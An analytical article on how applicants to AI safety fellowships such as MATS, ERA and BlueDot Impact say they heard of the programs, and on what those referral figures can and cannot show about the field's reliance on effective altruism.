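# How applicants hear of AI safety fellowships: the referral data since 2023

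## AI safety fellowships and the communities they recruit from

AI safety fellowships are selective, time-limited programs that train people to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Fellows usually have a mentor or follow a taught curriculum. Programs range from bootcamps of about five weeks to research placements that can be extended to more than a year. Few universities offer degrees in AI safety, so people from fields such as programming and physics often complete their first safety research, and get their first reference from someone in the field, through a fellowship.

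Application forms often ask how the applicant heard of the program. The answer, such as a friend, a job board or a university club, is called the referral source. Programs presumably ask so that they know where to advertise. A few have published their applicants' answers, including MATS and ERA (a fellowship in Cambridge, England) for their 2023 cohorts. Many early entrants to AI safety came through the effective altruism movement, and these answers are some of the only public numbers on how far the field still depends on it for recruits.

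### MATS, ARENA and BlueDot Impact

MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security, formerly ML Alignment Theory Scholars) is the largest of the mentored research programs. In autumn 2026 it ran for ten weeks in Berkeley and London, with mentors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and several research nonprofits. Applicants choose "streams", each a research agenda with one or more mentors. Fellows work full time on a research project and meet their mentor for at least an hour a week. They get $5,000 a month, a monthly computing budget of $8,000, housing and meals, according to MATS's *Apply by Jun. 7* (2026). They can then apply for a funded extension of six to twelve months, which roughly 80% of those who applied in recent cohorts received.

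ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, is a skills bootcamp. Participants spend four or five weeks in a shared London office, mostly programming in pairs. They build a small language model, study the internals of others, train agents by reinforcement learning and write tests of model behavior. In the last week they do a short project of their own. ARENA pays for travel, housing and food but offers no stipend. Some of its alumni have gone on to MATS, so the same person can appear in both programs' applicant figures.

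Many people come to BlueDot Impact, formerly AI Safety Fundamentals, before either of these. It runs free online courses in which small groups read about and discuss AI safety, and more than 10,000 people have taken one, according to its *About us* page. Ryan Kidd, co-executive director of MATS, recommended a BlueDot course to would-be applicants in *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, an episode of The Cognitive Revolution podcast recorded shortly before a January 2026 application deadline. He added that MATS does not give much weight to breadth of knowledge when selecting applicants, and he thought the course would help people more once they were in the program.

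### Effective altruism, LessWrong and 80,000 Hours

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to find and act on the most effective ways to do good, and it backed AI safety early. Someone might hear of a fellowship from a local EA group, at an EA conference, or on the EA Forum, the movement's discussion site.

LessWrong is a discussion site about reasoning and AI that the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky started in 2009. Its readers overlap heavily with effective altruists. A good deal of safety research also appears there. In a 2024 MATS survey, alumni reported LessWrong posts more often than any other kind of publication.

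80,000 Hours is a careers organization that grew out of effective altruism in Oxford. It publishes career advice, a podcast and a job board. ARENA says this job board is one of the places it advertises.

The totals for EA answers can change depending on whether the definition includes mentions of LessWrong or 80,000 Hours.

### How the MATS pilot found its participants

The first MATS cohort came out of AGI Safety Fundamentals, an online course that EA Cambridge, a local EA group, ran in 2021. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking.) The researcher Richard Ngo, who designed the curriculum, reported in *AGI Safety Fundamentals curriculum and application* (2021) that the latest round had around 150 participants and 25 facilitators. The organizers had advertised that round in places including AI safety mailing lists and the mailing list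 and Slack workspace for EA groups.

Late that year the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) wanted more people to work on the theory of alignment, or how to make an AI system pursue what its makers intend. SERI asked the mentors on the Cambridge course to name promising participants, rather than putting out an open call. It interviewed those named and paid them for a six-week trial at ten hours a week. The trial's only mentor was the researcher Evan Hubinger, who had led a discussion group in the course's first round. Participants worked through his reading list, and each rewrote and expanded an existing piece of research. Hubinger then judged the results to decide who would go on to two months of original work.

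Kidd, one of the participants, told The Cognitive Revolution that "like five of us" ended up in that first research program, all nominated from the course, with no open applications. SERI's account matches his on how participants were recruited. SERI expected the trial to produce 10 to 15 posts, more than five people would write if each wrote one, so Kidd's five are probably those who got through the trial to the research stage.

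If a form had asked that cohort how they heard of the program, everyone could have named the course or one of its mentors without mentioning effective altruism (EA). The course's title did not refer to the movement, and its EA connection has since become harder to see. In *Jamie Bernardi since St John's*, co-founder Jamie Bernardi recounts that the team that ran the course founded BlueDot Impact in August 2022. BlueDot now describes its beginnings as reading groups at the University of Cambridge, and its *About us* page does not mention EA. A MATS applicant who answers "BlueDot" today is therefore naming an organization that has past ties to EA but does not carry an EA label.

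SERI opened MATS to public applications for its second round, in summer 2022. Applicants wrote answers to questions that each mentor had set. Late that year, MATS still described its ideal applicant as someone who understood the field as well as a graduate of AGI Safety Fundamentals would. The summer 2023 round drew 461 applicants, according to Rocket, Gil and colleagues (2023), and the summer 2026 round drew 2,203. MATS now tells applicants that they need no prior experience in AI safety.

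The MATS pilot is a poor baseline because the mentors of one course picked its few participants, who could hardly have come from anywhere else. Once MATS opened applications to the public, the share from that source was almost certain to fall, whether or not the ties between AI safety and effective altruism were changing. Comparisons among the later, open rounds are more informative.

### From hearing of a program to becoming an alumnus

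In June 2026 MATS posted the call for its autumn program on the EA Forum, and the same call went out on DMANET, a mailing list for researchers in discrete mathematics and algorithms. Two applicants to the same ten-week program in Berkeley could therefore have given completely different referral answers.

Some people who hear of a fellowship fill in an interest form, a short form that comes before a full application and often does not lead to one. When the team behind the Cambridge course announced its new organization, BlueDot Impact, it invited readers to register their interest in future courses. MATS sponsored a podcast and invited listeners to leave their names to hear when applications opened. Leaving a name takes about a minute. MATS estimated that its general application for summer 2026 took one to two hours, and candidates who advanced had reference checks, coding tests, work tests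 or interviews over the following two months. A referral percentage from interest forms therefore describes people who were curious, many of whom may never have applied.

The program then screens its applicants. MATS first reviewed applications centrally for the Summer 2026 cohort; before that, each stream reviewed its own (MATS 2026). The program used a language model to remove applicants who clearly fell short, scored the rest against rubrics that a language model also applied, and let the stronger ones apply to particular mentors, who ranked them. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* has the counts. The last column below divides the same 126 offers by the number of people at each stage.

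| Stage, MATS summer 2026 | People | Share of all applicants | Offers as a share of this row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% | 5.7% |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 90.4% | 6.3% |
| Reached the mentors' review | 804 | 36.5% | 15.7% |
| Ranked by at least one stream | 189 | 8.6% | 66.7% |
| Offered a place | 126 | 5.7% | 100% |

The acceptance rate was about 6% or about 16%, depending on who counts as an applicant. Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that, for an earlier cohort, MATS had accepted 4 or 5% of the people who filled in the first form and about 7% of those who went on to apply to particular mentors. He suggested that applicants look at the higher figure.

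The meaning of "accepted" can be unclear. ARENA received 571 applications for its May and June 2026 bootcamp. Its impact report gives 30 offers in one passage and 35 people selected in another. Eight of the 35 could not attend, which is consistent with the 27 who started; 26 finished. In summer 2023, MATS accepted 69 people into a remote training phase and 60 of them continued to the research phase, so a chart of "the cohort" might describe either group.

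Once fellows become alumni, the program mostly knows what they choose to tell it. MATS's 2024 survey reached 72 people, or 46% of the alumni of its first four rounds. Of those, 78% were doing alignment research, in a job or independently. That is about 56 of some 157 alumni, so the survey alone confirms that only 36% of all alumni were doing this work. The true share is very likely higher, but the survey data can't show by how much. A 2025 survey had 123 respondents, and MATS cautions that they lean toward engaged and successful alumni.

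Referral figures show a trend only if they come from the same stage of the application process each year. Suppose that 300 of the 2,203 applicants to MATS for summer 2026 had heard of it from an EA group, as had 40 of the 126 people who received offers. EA groups would then account for 14% of applicants and 32% of offers. If those shares stayed the same the next year, someone who compared the first year's 32% with the second year's 14% would wrongly conclude that EA recruitment had fallen sharply.

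### What a change in referrals would mean

The referral data that programs have published since 2023 may show whether recruitment is moving away from EA channels. If a smaller share of applicants comes through those channels, the field is recruiting more independently of the movement and would lose fewer applicants in a bad year for EA groups and conferences. It would also be reaching people whom those groups and conferences had not reached. The share of applicants matters more here than the number, because a program whose applicant pool has grown almost fivefold in three years, as MATS's has, could receive more applicants from EA groups than ever while depending on them less.

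Referral data cannot show who funds a program, and a program's referral sources and funders can change independently. Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), a grantmaker with close ties to effective altruism (EA), recommended three grants totaling $195,000 for early work on MATS. In late 2022 MATS also had money from the Long-Term Future Fund, one of a family of EA grantmaking funds. The same money would have supported an applicant who found the program on a mathematics mailing list and one who came from an EA student group.

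Referral data also don't show what fellows believe. A person can click on a listing at 80,000 Hours without ever having read about effective altruism, and a committed effective altruist can hear of a fellowship from a thesis supervisor. Programs have to ask separately about prior ties, meaning an applicant's earlier involvement with effective altruism or AI safety. Kidd, for example, discovered effective altruism while working on a doctorate in physics, and it changed the direction of his career, according to BlueDot Stories' *Why AI Safety Needs Founders*. But he entered MATS by nomination from a course, so he could have answered a referral question completely and honestly by naming only that course.

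## What programs have published on how applicants heard of them

Few programs have published how applicants said they heard of them, and some did so in pieces mainly about something else. MATS included a chart of the answers in a May 2023 post responding to critics of fast growth in AI safety. ERA included one in a review of its 2023 hiring round. The most detailed percentages come from BlueDot Impact. Adam Jones's *Getting good people retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)* (2024) gives them for one round of its AI alignment course. Jones followed it with a small survey, *What do applicants mean when they say they come from LinkedIn?* (2024).

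The table includes the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) for comparison. LTFF makes grants and does not run a fellowship, but it also asks applicants how they heard of it, and one of its staff gave a rough breakdown of the answers in 2023.

| Source of the data | People asked | Question | Answer format | Number of answers | Leading sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, May 2023 | People who filled in the interest form for summer 2023 | "How did you hear about us?" | Not stated | 381 | AI safety and EA communities (no percentages in the text) |
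| ERA, 2023 | Applicants to a summer fellowship on existential risks | Wording not given | Not stated | Not given; there were 631 applications | Personal connections and EA community sources (no percentages in the text) |
| Jones, March 2024 course | Applicants to BlueDot's AI alignment course | Where they heard about the course (exact wording not given) | Staff sorted the answers into rough categories | Not given | Of those accepted: EA community 20%, generic referrals 20%, 80,000 Hours 15%, web search 8% |
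| Jones, July 2024 | 125 BlueDot applicants who had answered "LinkedIn" | "Where did you hear about the course?" | Choice of one option from five | 51 | Other people's posts 26, adverts 15 |
| LTFF, 2023 | Grant applicants | "How applicant heard about us" (the name of the data field) | Not stated; percentages are a staff estimate | About 200 | EA community 50–60%, AI safety and EA programs 10–15% |

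The rows cover different stages of the application process, so they can't be read as a trend. MATS asked people who had expressed interest, ERA counted applications, and BlueDot's main percentages describe people it had accepted.

### MATS in 2023

In spring 2023, critics argued that programs like MATS were expanding AI safety too quickly. They worried, among other things, that such programs would bring more people into machine learning, some of whom would end up making AI systems more powerful instead of safer. MATS replied that most of its scholars (now called fellows) would have gone into AI anyway. It also said that it designed its outreach to attract people who wanted to reduce the risk of a global catastrophe, and it offered the referral chart as support.

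MATS thus had a reason to present its recruits as community insiders. It wrote that they "generally come from AI safety and EA communities", without separating the two. That would be true whether most respondents had come from LessWrong and AI safety Slack workspaces and only a few from EA groups, or the reverse.

The summary also refers to scholars, but the chart covers people who had filled in an interest form. Applications were still open when MATS discussed the post with readers, so it had not yet chosen the 60 scholars who took part in that summer's research phase. Those scholars may have heard of MATS in the same ways as the 381 respondents, but the chart doesn't show whether they did.

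MATS said it advertised mainly through word of mouth, AI safety Slack workspaces, the AGI Safety Fundamentals and 80,000 Hours job boards, LessWrong, and the EA Forum. Applicants' answers about how they heard of the program were concentrated in the same channels, as one would expect.

For summer 2023, MATS tried to reach a wider audience. It posted on Twitter, and Rob Miles, who makes videos explaining AI safety, mentioned the program on his YouTube and TikTok channels. MATS also aimed more of its advertising at AI safety student groups, which had been growing. It expected the wider advertising to lower the average quality of applicants somewhat, but said it had "yet to see a massive influx" from Twitter and the videos. That was an impression partway through a round, and MATS gave no count. Even if 40 of the 381 respondents, more than a tenth, had come from those sources, few people would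 call that a massive influx.

About 10% of MATS scholars were postdoctoral researchers, and MATS wanted more. Its advertising relied on the AI safety community to reach senior researchers, and MATS thought the community was not doing this adequately.

The program promised readers updated applicant statistics once applications had closed. Rocket and colleagues published a long retrospective on the same cohort, but it has no referral figures. It covers the scholars' degrees, what they would otherwise have done that summer and how many productive hours they thought they had gained from coaching. It is also unclear how many of the 381 people on the interest form were among the 461 who applied, so dividing one number by the other would not give a response rate.

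### ERA in 2023

ERA, then short for the Existential Risk Alliance, received 631 applications from 556 people for a summer research fellowship on several threats to humanity's survival. Some people applied to work on more than one threat. Of the applications, 167 were for AI governance and 127 for technical AI safety, together about 47% of the total. Another 100 were for climate change, 96 for biosecurity and 51 for nuclear risk, and most of the rest were for a miscellaneous category.

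ERA reported that personal connections and various EA community sources were the most common referral sources, but it did not separate AI applicants from the others. If most applicants who wanted to work on climate change had heard of the fellowship from a university department, and most who wanted to work on AI had heard from an EA group, the combined chart would make the AI applicants look less dependent on EA than they were. It could just as easily make them look more dependent, and the error can't be corrected without a breakdown by topic.

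A smaller uncertainty is that some people may be counted twice, because ERA described the chart as covering applications and a person could apply under two topics. Up to 75 of the 631 entries could be repeats.

ERA also compared the referral sources of its fellows with those of its applicants. It accepted 5% of applicants overall, and it found that the number of fellows from each source was fairly close to 5% of the applicants from that source. This suggests that its selection process left the mix of sources roughly unchanged.

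But ERA accepted only 31 people, so a source that supplied a tenth of the applications would be expected to supply about three fellows. If ERA had accepted that source's applicants at twice the rate of everyone else, the expected number would be five or six, and a difference of two or three people could easily arise by chance. ERA's comparison makes a very strong preference for one large source unlikely, but it can't rule out a moderate one.

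### BlueDot Impact in 2024

BlueDot runs a course and not a fellowship, but it published its figures in the text and not just in a chart.

BlueDot asked people on the application form where they had heard of the course, and staff then sorted the answers into rough categories. By Jones's count, someone else had recommended the course in about 51% of applications. Among the people BlueDot accepted, the figure was 60%, which he divided as follows:

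- 20% came from "the EA community broadly".
- 20% came from what he called generic referrals, with no particular source attached.
- 15% came from 80,000 Hours, through either its website or its career advising.
- 5% came from a group of smaller sources: MATS, the research organization GovAI, the Atlas Fellowship, the YouTube channel Rational Animations, and Rob Miles.

Web search was the largest category after recommendations, at 8% of both applications and accepted participants. The remaining accepted participants, about 32%, were in categories for which Jones published no share. These include LessWrong and LinkedIn, neither of which can have accounted for much more than 8%, since neither was larger than web search.

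The EA share of accepted participants is therefore 20%, or 35% if 80,000 Hours is included. The corresponding shares of all applicants are not public. 80,000 Hours probably accounted for less than 15% of applicants, because BlueDot accepted people who came from there at an unusually high rate.

People with a recommendation made up 51% of applicants and 60% of those accepted, so they were about 1.4 times as likely to be accepted as people without one.

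Acceptance rates differed much more between some individual sources. BlueDot accepted 63% of applicants from LessWrong and 58% of those from 80,000 Hours, but 15% of those from Rational Animations and 14% of those from its paid LinkedIn adverts, the lowest rate of any source. If LessWrong and the LinkedIn adverts had sent equal numbers of applicants, anyone who saw only the list of participants would conclude that LessWrong was reaching more than four times as many people.

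Assessors considered the referral source only if an applicant mentioned it in the main answers. BlueDot made most of its decisions on three open questions, and Jones suspected that applicants referred by LessWrong and 80,000 Hours did well because they already shared BlueDot's view of AI safety and had thought about how they might contribute. If so, the acceptance rate partly measures how familiar applicants already were with these ideas. Jones later looked up a few rejected applicants and concluded that BlueDot probably should have accepted them.

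Participants' performance on the course gives a partial check. Of those from LessWrong, 30% submitted a project that BlueDot rated as high quality, compared with 15% for the whole course. Jones suggested that people who use a forum like LessWrong are used to doing small research projects and writing them up. The figure for 80,000 Hours was 16%, although its applicants had been accepted almost as often as LessWrong's. Rational Animations had a low acceptance rate, but 45% of the few people accepted from it missed at most one session, the highest share for any source, compared with about 30% of all participants.

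None of the participants from LinkedIn adverts submitted a high-quality project, and a third dropped out, compared with 17% overall. Jones cautioned that this group was very small.

ERA found that acceptances from each source roughly followed applications, while BlueDot found that they clearly did not. These results are compatible, because ERA's 31 places were too few to reveal any but a large difference, and it did not report on the same sources. BlueDot's largest differences were between community websites and paid adverts, and ERA did not say whether it had bought any advertising.

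### What "LinkedIn" meant

Many BlueDot applicants wrote only that they had heard of the course on LinkedIn. Staff disagreed about whether to count these applicants as coming from paid adverts. The choice considerably changed their estimates of how well the adverts were working, so they decided to ask the applicants.

BlueDot Impact wrote to 125 people who had said they heard of it through LinkedIn when they applied to its courses on AI safety or biosecurity between mid-April and mid-July 2024. It asked them to choose the most likely source from five options: an advert, someone else's post, a message, "can't remember" or "other". Of the 51 who replied, 26 had seen someone else's post and 15 had seen an advert. Five had come across the course on LinkedIn in some other unpaid way, such as on a stranger's profile, and one had seen a job listing. Four could not remember, though all had applied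 within about the previous three months.

BlueDot concluded that it could attribute at least 32% of these applications to its adverts, based on 15 of the 47 people who remembered. That figure holds for the whole group only if the 74 people who never replied resembled those who did. "At least" is too strong, because an advert was confirmed for only 15 of 125 people, or 12%. BlueDot had also told respondents to count posts from its own course accounts as adverts, reasoning that nearly everyone who interacted with those accounts had seen a paid post.

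More than half of the people who remembered had seen somebody other than BlueDot share the course on LinkedIn. A "LinkedIn" entry in a referral chart therefore does not necessarily mean that a program advertised to strangers. The survey did not ask who shared the course, so it could have been an effective altruist, a colleague at a software company, or both.

### BlueDot's adverts a few months later

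*AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective* (Jones, 2024) gives the cost of adverts for the next round but no new referral breakdown. A search found no later one from BlueDot. The advert costs show how quickly a referral source can change.

For the June course, BlueDot spent £75.83 on LinkedIn adverts for each application they produced and £227.59 for each applicant it accepted. Dividing the first figure by the second gives an acceptance rate of 33%, up from 14% in March. BlueDot had used completely different advert designs and changed its application form, so the improvement can't be attributed to the adverts alone. The same calculation for Twitter gives about 40%, at a higher cost per person. Reddit adverts cost more than £1,500 per application and produced no accepted applicants.

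A referral chart for the June course would presumably have shown a larger share of participants coming from LinkedIn adverts than the March chart did, because the advertising campaign was better, even if EA groups were sending as many people as before.

### Grant applicants to the Long-Term Future Fund

Someone at the LTFF skimmed the referral answers in the "top 200 or so" applications and estimated that 50–60% had come through the EA community and 10–15% through AI safety or EA programs such as MATS and GovAI. The estimates were 5–10% each for direct outreach by the fund, for recommendations from experienced community members, and for LessWrong and 80,000 Hours combined. They were less than 5% each for career advising, earlier applicants and online searches.

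These are loose estimates, and the LTFF warned that the data were limited, but they are among the few published percentages from 2023. They are far above the 20% that BlueDot reported for the EA community the following year.

Much of that gap could come from how the two organizations categorized responses. The LTFF counted personal connections as part of the EA community, along with the EA Forum, local groups and events. BlueDot put recommendations with no stated source in a separate category. Adding those recommendations to BlueDot's EA category brings the total to 40%, which is probably too high, since some must have come from people with no link to EA. The remaining gap is about what one would expect between a fund with an EA identity and a free public course. It is weak evidence of any change from one year to the next.

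Neither BlueDot nor the LTFF named a category for university courses or for recommendations from staff at AI companies. They may have counted people who came by those routes in broader categories. For example, BlueDot could have counted a lecturer's suggestion as a generic referral, and the LTFF might have counted an engineer at an AI company as an experienced member of the community. The published breakdowns therefore would not show whether these routes have become more important.

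### Programs that recruit from one another

Some applicants to both the LTFF and BlueDot heard of them through another program. The share was 10–15% for the LTFF, perhaps because fellows often need a grant when their fellowship ends. It was at most 5% for BlueDot, which fits its position as a first step into the field.

Several programs have described people moving from one program to another without counting this as a referral source. ERA forwarded some of its 2023 candidates to MATS and to programs in Switzerland and Chicago. In the summer of 2023, O'Rourke and McDougall ran the second ARENA bootcamp, where participants mixed with the alignment researchers who worked from MATS's London office. Several participants went on to ERA's fellowship. The organizers were pleased with this route and hoped others would continue to MATS.

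As with the MATS pilot, people who move from one program to the next in this chain can truthfully name the previous program and no EA source. As the number of fellowships grows, more applicants could answer this way, which would lower the share who name EA directly even if just as many people still entered the chain through EA groups.

### Programs without a public breakdown

MATS had far more applicants for summer 2026 than in 2023 and analyzed them in much more detail. Its *Part B — 10.0 process & design questions* contains nine analyses, on topics such as whether applicants were matched with their preferred mentors and whether AI-written text hurt their chances. None covers how applicants heard of the program.

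MATS's *B3 — Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* comes closest to covering how applicants heard of the program. It uses their answers about which courses, programs and organizations they had been involved with, and for how long. Another MATS analysis found that mentors were more likely to rank applicants who had a reference from an AI safety organization. Those referees may well have told the applicants about MATS, but the analysis has no data on whether they did.

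About 570 of the roughly 2,200 applicants to that MATS cohort, or 26%, had applied before, which would complicate any chart of how applicants heard of the program. A returning applicant who is asked might name the channel from their first attempt, name whatever reminded them to try again, or just say that they had applied before. This ambiguity would affect an even larger share of the applicants who got close to an offer, because MATS mentors ranked 15.2% of returning applicants and 6.2% of newcomers.

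ARENA's impact report on its autumn 2024 bootcamp describes the jobs, degrees and home countries of the 33 participants, selected from about 350 applications, but not how they had found the program. Finding high-quality participants was the first of ARENA's four measures of success for the bootcamp. ARENA left out some details of its selection process to avoid problems in later rounds, and did not say whether those details included referral sources.

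PIBBSS, which brings researchers from fields such as biology and the social sciences into AI safety, had a more senior group of fellows in 2024 than the year before. PIBBSS did not explain in its retrospective how it found them. That information would have been good evidence on whether a program can recruit established academics without using the AI safety community's own channels.

SPAR, which matches applicants with mentors on research projects, has published some figures about applications for fall 2025, but searches found no referral breakdown. It accepted 13% of people who applied to one or two projects and 33% of those who applied to six to ten. Searches also found no referral breakdown from Pivotal or LASR Labs, which run research fellowships in London, from AI Safety Camp, which organizes online research teams, or from Apart Research, which is known for its weekend research competitions.

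ML4Good, which runs short bootcamps around the world, collects referral data when people apply. Its summer 2026 application form includes the question "How did you find out about ML4Good?", with twelve answers to choose from and a space for others. With a fixed list, ML4Good could compare rounds without staff having to interpret each reply.

There are no referral numbers for ML4Good, but Carolina Oliveira, who worked there and has since left, described its recruitment in an interview with Gergő Gaspar. She said a typical round drew 130 to 150 applications for about 20 places. ML4Good had begun mainly with students at its founder's university and had lately been trying to attract people working in industry. She said that reaching people beyond its "existing bubble" was a major difficulty. ML4Good had not worked out where to find them or what to say to them, and the problem was becoming more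 pressing because it had more bootcamps to fill.

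## What the referral question measures and which answers count as effective altruist

In 2023 MATS asked people "How did you hear about us?", and ML4Good's 2026 form has nearly the same question. Someone who has come across a program in several places has several true answers. Staff must then decide which answers count as effective altruist (EA), and many are hard to classify. Which answer people give and how staff classify it can each move the EA share by tens of percentage points, even if the same people apply.

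### One applicant, four questions

A student might read about a fellowship on LessWrong in 2022 and do nothing about it. In 2024 she joins an AI safety group at her university, whose organizers mention the same fellowship. She takes a BlueDot course in 2025, and her discussion leader recommends it. That autumn a researcher at an AI company posts on X that applications are open, and she applies the same evening.

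An applicant's answer, and whether it counts as effective altruist (EA), both depend on the question. Narrow EA channels carry the movement's name, such as local EA groups, EA conferences and the EA Forum. Broad EA channels also include organizations with EA origins or close links to the movement, such as 80,000 Hours.

| Question on the form | Her answer | Narrow EA channel? | Broad EA channel? |
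|---|---|---|---|
| Where did you first hear of us? | LessWrong | No | Yes, if LessWrong counts |
| What led you to apply? | A post on X | No | No |
| Where have you heard of us? Select all that apply | LessWrong, university group, BlueDot, X | No | Yes, if LessWrong or BlueDot counts |
| Have you been involved in effective altruism? | Yes or no, depending on what she thinks counts | Not a referral source | Not a referral source |

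If every applicant had her history, a program that asked about first contact would report that everyone came from LessWrong, while one that asked what led people to apply would report that everyone came from X. The same program could report both results in consecutive years by rewording the question.

The first two questions also measure different years. Her first contact came three years before she applied, so that answer shows where the program was visible in 2022. If EA groups had stopped mentioning fellowships in 2024, applicants would still name them as a first contact for years afterward. Answers about what led people to apply would change almost at once, but they might also change because the program hired someone to run its X account.

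"How did you hear about us?" doesn't specify whether applicants should give their first or last contact. Some will give the first, some the last, and others the one they remember best. The 381 answers that MATS collected in 2023 may well include all three.

The question about involvement in EA concerns the student herself. She could say no because she has never been to an EA meeting, or yes because she went twice to an EA reading group that the organizers of her university group also ran.

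### One answer or several

When people can give several answers, most do. *Challenges in recruiting and retaining adolescents with abuse-related posttraumatic stress disorder* describes a clinical trial in which people could list every way they had heard of it. Of 51 respondents, 82.4% listed more than one source, and the average was 3.2. A form that allowed only one answer per person would have missed more than two-thirds of the 163 mentions.

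When people can give several answers, an answer's share can be calculated out of all people or all mentions. About 22 of those 51 people had found the trial through an internet search, which is 43% of the people but 13% of the mentions. Either figure could appear in a chart as the share for "internet search".

*EA Survey 2022*, part of a recurring survey of people involved in effective altruism (EA), found that 13.5% of respondents had first heard of EA through 80,000 Hours. When respondents could select everything that had been important in getting them involved, 58.0% selected 80,000 Hours. Most of the people it helped to bring in had therefore first heard of EA somewhere else. A fellowship that replaced a first-contact question with a list could see a similar increase for any organization that people tend to encounter after first hearing of the field but before applying.

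How staff count free-text answers can also change which sources rank highest. In *Empirical data on how teenagers hear about EA*, the organizer of Leaf, which runs programs for British teenagers, sorted answers from 63 participants who had already heard of EA. When the organizer counted only each person's first or main source, the most common were Leaf itself, another youth program called Non-Trivial, and school. When the count included every source a participant mentioned, even briefly, the most common were Leaf and friends. Friends may be especially easy to undercount, because a friend usually passes on something such as a link or a course, and the respondent names that instead.

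### What the form lists

A fixed list of answers makes rounds easier to compare, but it also changes what people report. After the 2008 US presidential election, pollsters asked voters which issue had mattered most to them. Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* reports that 58% of voters given five options chose the economy, compared with 35% of those who answered in their own words. Only 8% of voters given the list named an issue that wasn't on it, compared with 43% of those who weren't given the list.

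If a form has no option for EA groups, an applicant who came through one will therefore often pick another listed option, even when there is a space for "other". This could happen with *AI Safety Fellowship Application*, a form for a program of weekly discussions and a final project. It includes the question "How did you discover this program?" The options are email, digital poster, friend, Discord (a chat service), class, tabling (a staffed table, usually at a campus event), flyers and other, with none for EA, LessWrong or 80,000 Hours.

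Most of those options name a medium, and an EA group can use any of them. If the group's organizer emailed its members about the fellowship, a member who applied could accurately choose "email". The program would learn that email reaches applicants, which may be all it wants to know. But its data could show almost no EA recruitment even if most applicants had come from that mailing list.

The order of the options matters somewhat less. People who fill in a form themselves tend to favor answers near the top. In one experiment, 57% of respondents said that a personal trait described them when it was first on the list, compared with 42% when it was last, according to Pew Research Center's *When Online Survey Respondents Only ‘Select Some That Apply’*. That effect was unusually large, as the average for lists of this kind across 21 of Pew's surveys was 3 percentage points. A fellowship that listed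 its options alphabetically would probably have 80,000 Hours first, since digits usually sort before letters, and might slightly overstate referrals from it every year. The error would affect a trend only if the order changed. Pew shuffles the options for each respondent where it can, which spreads the error evenly.

Programs that want several answers can use one checklist or a separate yes-or-no question for each channel. Pew randomly assigned 4,581 American adults to one format or the other and asked whether various bad things had happened to them or their families. The yes-or-no questions produced figures 8 points higher on average, but the ranking of the events hardly changed. *Does "Yes or No" on the Telephone Mean the Same...* (Smyth, Christian and Dillman, 2008) describes the same tendency in earlier experiments.

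The layout may explain part of this. *Comparison of Select-All-That-Apply Items with Yes/No Forced Choice Items* found no difference when both formats appeared as grids, but people selected more items when each yes-or-no question stood alone.

Pew concluded that the higher figures were more accurate, because people seldom claim a bankruptcy or an addiction they never had. That reasoning is weaker for referral sources, since an applicant who vaguely remembers seeing a fellowship on the EA Forum loses nothing by answering yes. If the 8-point gap did carry over, a program that switched formats could see its EA group share rise from 20% to 28% and wrongly report a revival in EA recruitment. Comparing the rank order of its channels would be safer than comparing the percentages.

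### What applicants remember

According to research reviewed in *Examining the relationship between processing fluency and memory for source information*, people find it harder to remember where they learned something than what they learned, and their memory for the source is worse when the possible sources are similar. For example, an applicant who confuses LessWrong with the EA Forum shifts an answer between the broad and narrow EA categories.

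The EA Survey has the same problem over longer periods. *EA Survey 2017 Series How Do People Get Into EA* warned that respondents might be recalling something from five or more years earlier, or might have encountered several sources within a short time and be unable to tell which came first. It added that a "cannot remember" option could only partly reduce these errors.

A shorter delay doesn't solve the problem. For the Reuters Institute's *'I Saw the News on Facebook'*, Antonis Kalogeropoulos and Nic Newman tracked the browsing of a panel of British internet users, then asked them which news organization had published a story they had visited. Fewer than half of those who arrived from a search engine or social media could name it. Most remembered the platform, according to *UK news brands are often ignored or misremembered when accessed via search*. In a later paper from the same institute,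 which covered 6,811 people, participants were questioned only 10 to 48 hours after the visit, according to WARC, a marketing publication.

This kind of forgetting would probably lower the EA share. Suppose 80,000 Hours lists a fellowship, someone shares the listing on LinkedIn, and a reader follows it and applies. If the reader remembers the platform but forgets the publisher, the program records "LinkedIn". BlueDot's LinkedIn survey, in which the most common answer was someone else's post, fits this pattern. As more people find fellowships through social media, EA organizations could get less credit for the same amount of recruiting. Readers in the British study remembered a few news brands, including the BBC and the Guardian, much better than the rest, so applicants may be less likely to forget a very familiar name.

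### What applicants think the program wants to hear

People also adjust their answers to make a good impression. Pew notes that survey respondents understate how much they drink and overstate how often they go to church, though less when no interviewer is present. An application form has no interviewer, but the person who reads it may decide whether the applicant gets a place.

*Faking to Fit in* (2020) proposes that job applicants adjust the personality they present to match the employer's culture. Experimental support is mixed. In *The Effect of Organizational Culture on Faking in the Job Interview*, Canagasuriam and Roulin (2021) found that an organization's culture didn't affect how much applicants faked, but did indirectly affect which traits they faked, by shaping their idea of the ideal candidate.

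Both papers are about personality, and applicants have less reason to lie about how they heard of a program. But the student who heard of her fellowship in four places can pick the answer she thinks the selectors will like without lying. She can name LessWrong if she thinks they read it, or the post on X if she thinks they want people from outside the usual circles. It is hard to say whether this raises or lowers the published figures. A program could receive fewer EA answers from exactly the same people if it began to present itself as more academic, or if its applicants came to see an EA connection as a liability.

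### Tracked links

A program can avoid some of these problems by giving each channel its own web address and counting the people who arrive through it. MATS set up dedicated addresses for listeners of The Cognitive Revolution before its summer 2026 program. One was in the show notes for Kidd's episode, and the host, Nathan Labenz, read out a shorter one. MATS's published analyses of that cohort give no count for either.

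A tracked link records only an applicant's last contact. MATS advertised the same round on the EA Forum, in *Apply to MATS Summer 2026*, with the same January 18 deadline. Someone who read that post and later followed the link in the podcast's show notes would count as a podcast recruit, while a listener who heard the web address and later searched for MATS by name would not.

Medical researchers have compared the two kinds of evidence more closely. Christensen, Riis and colleagues gave each online advertising campaign for a fertility study of Danish women its own link, and also asked participants how they had heard of the study (*Costs and Efficiency of Online and Offline Recruitment Methods*, 2017). The links identified 3,866 people. Another 119 named one of the advertising sites but had not arrived through a tracked link.

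Most campaigns had few such cases, but Facebook had 50, compared with 230 people identified by the tracking links. Tracking alone would have missed about 18% of the Facebook total. Some of those 50 may have seen a friend's post rather than an advert, so the true share missed could be smaller.

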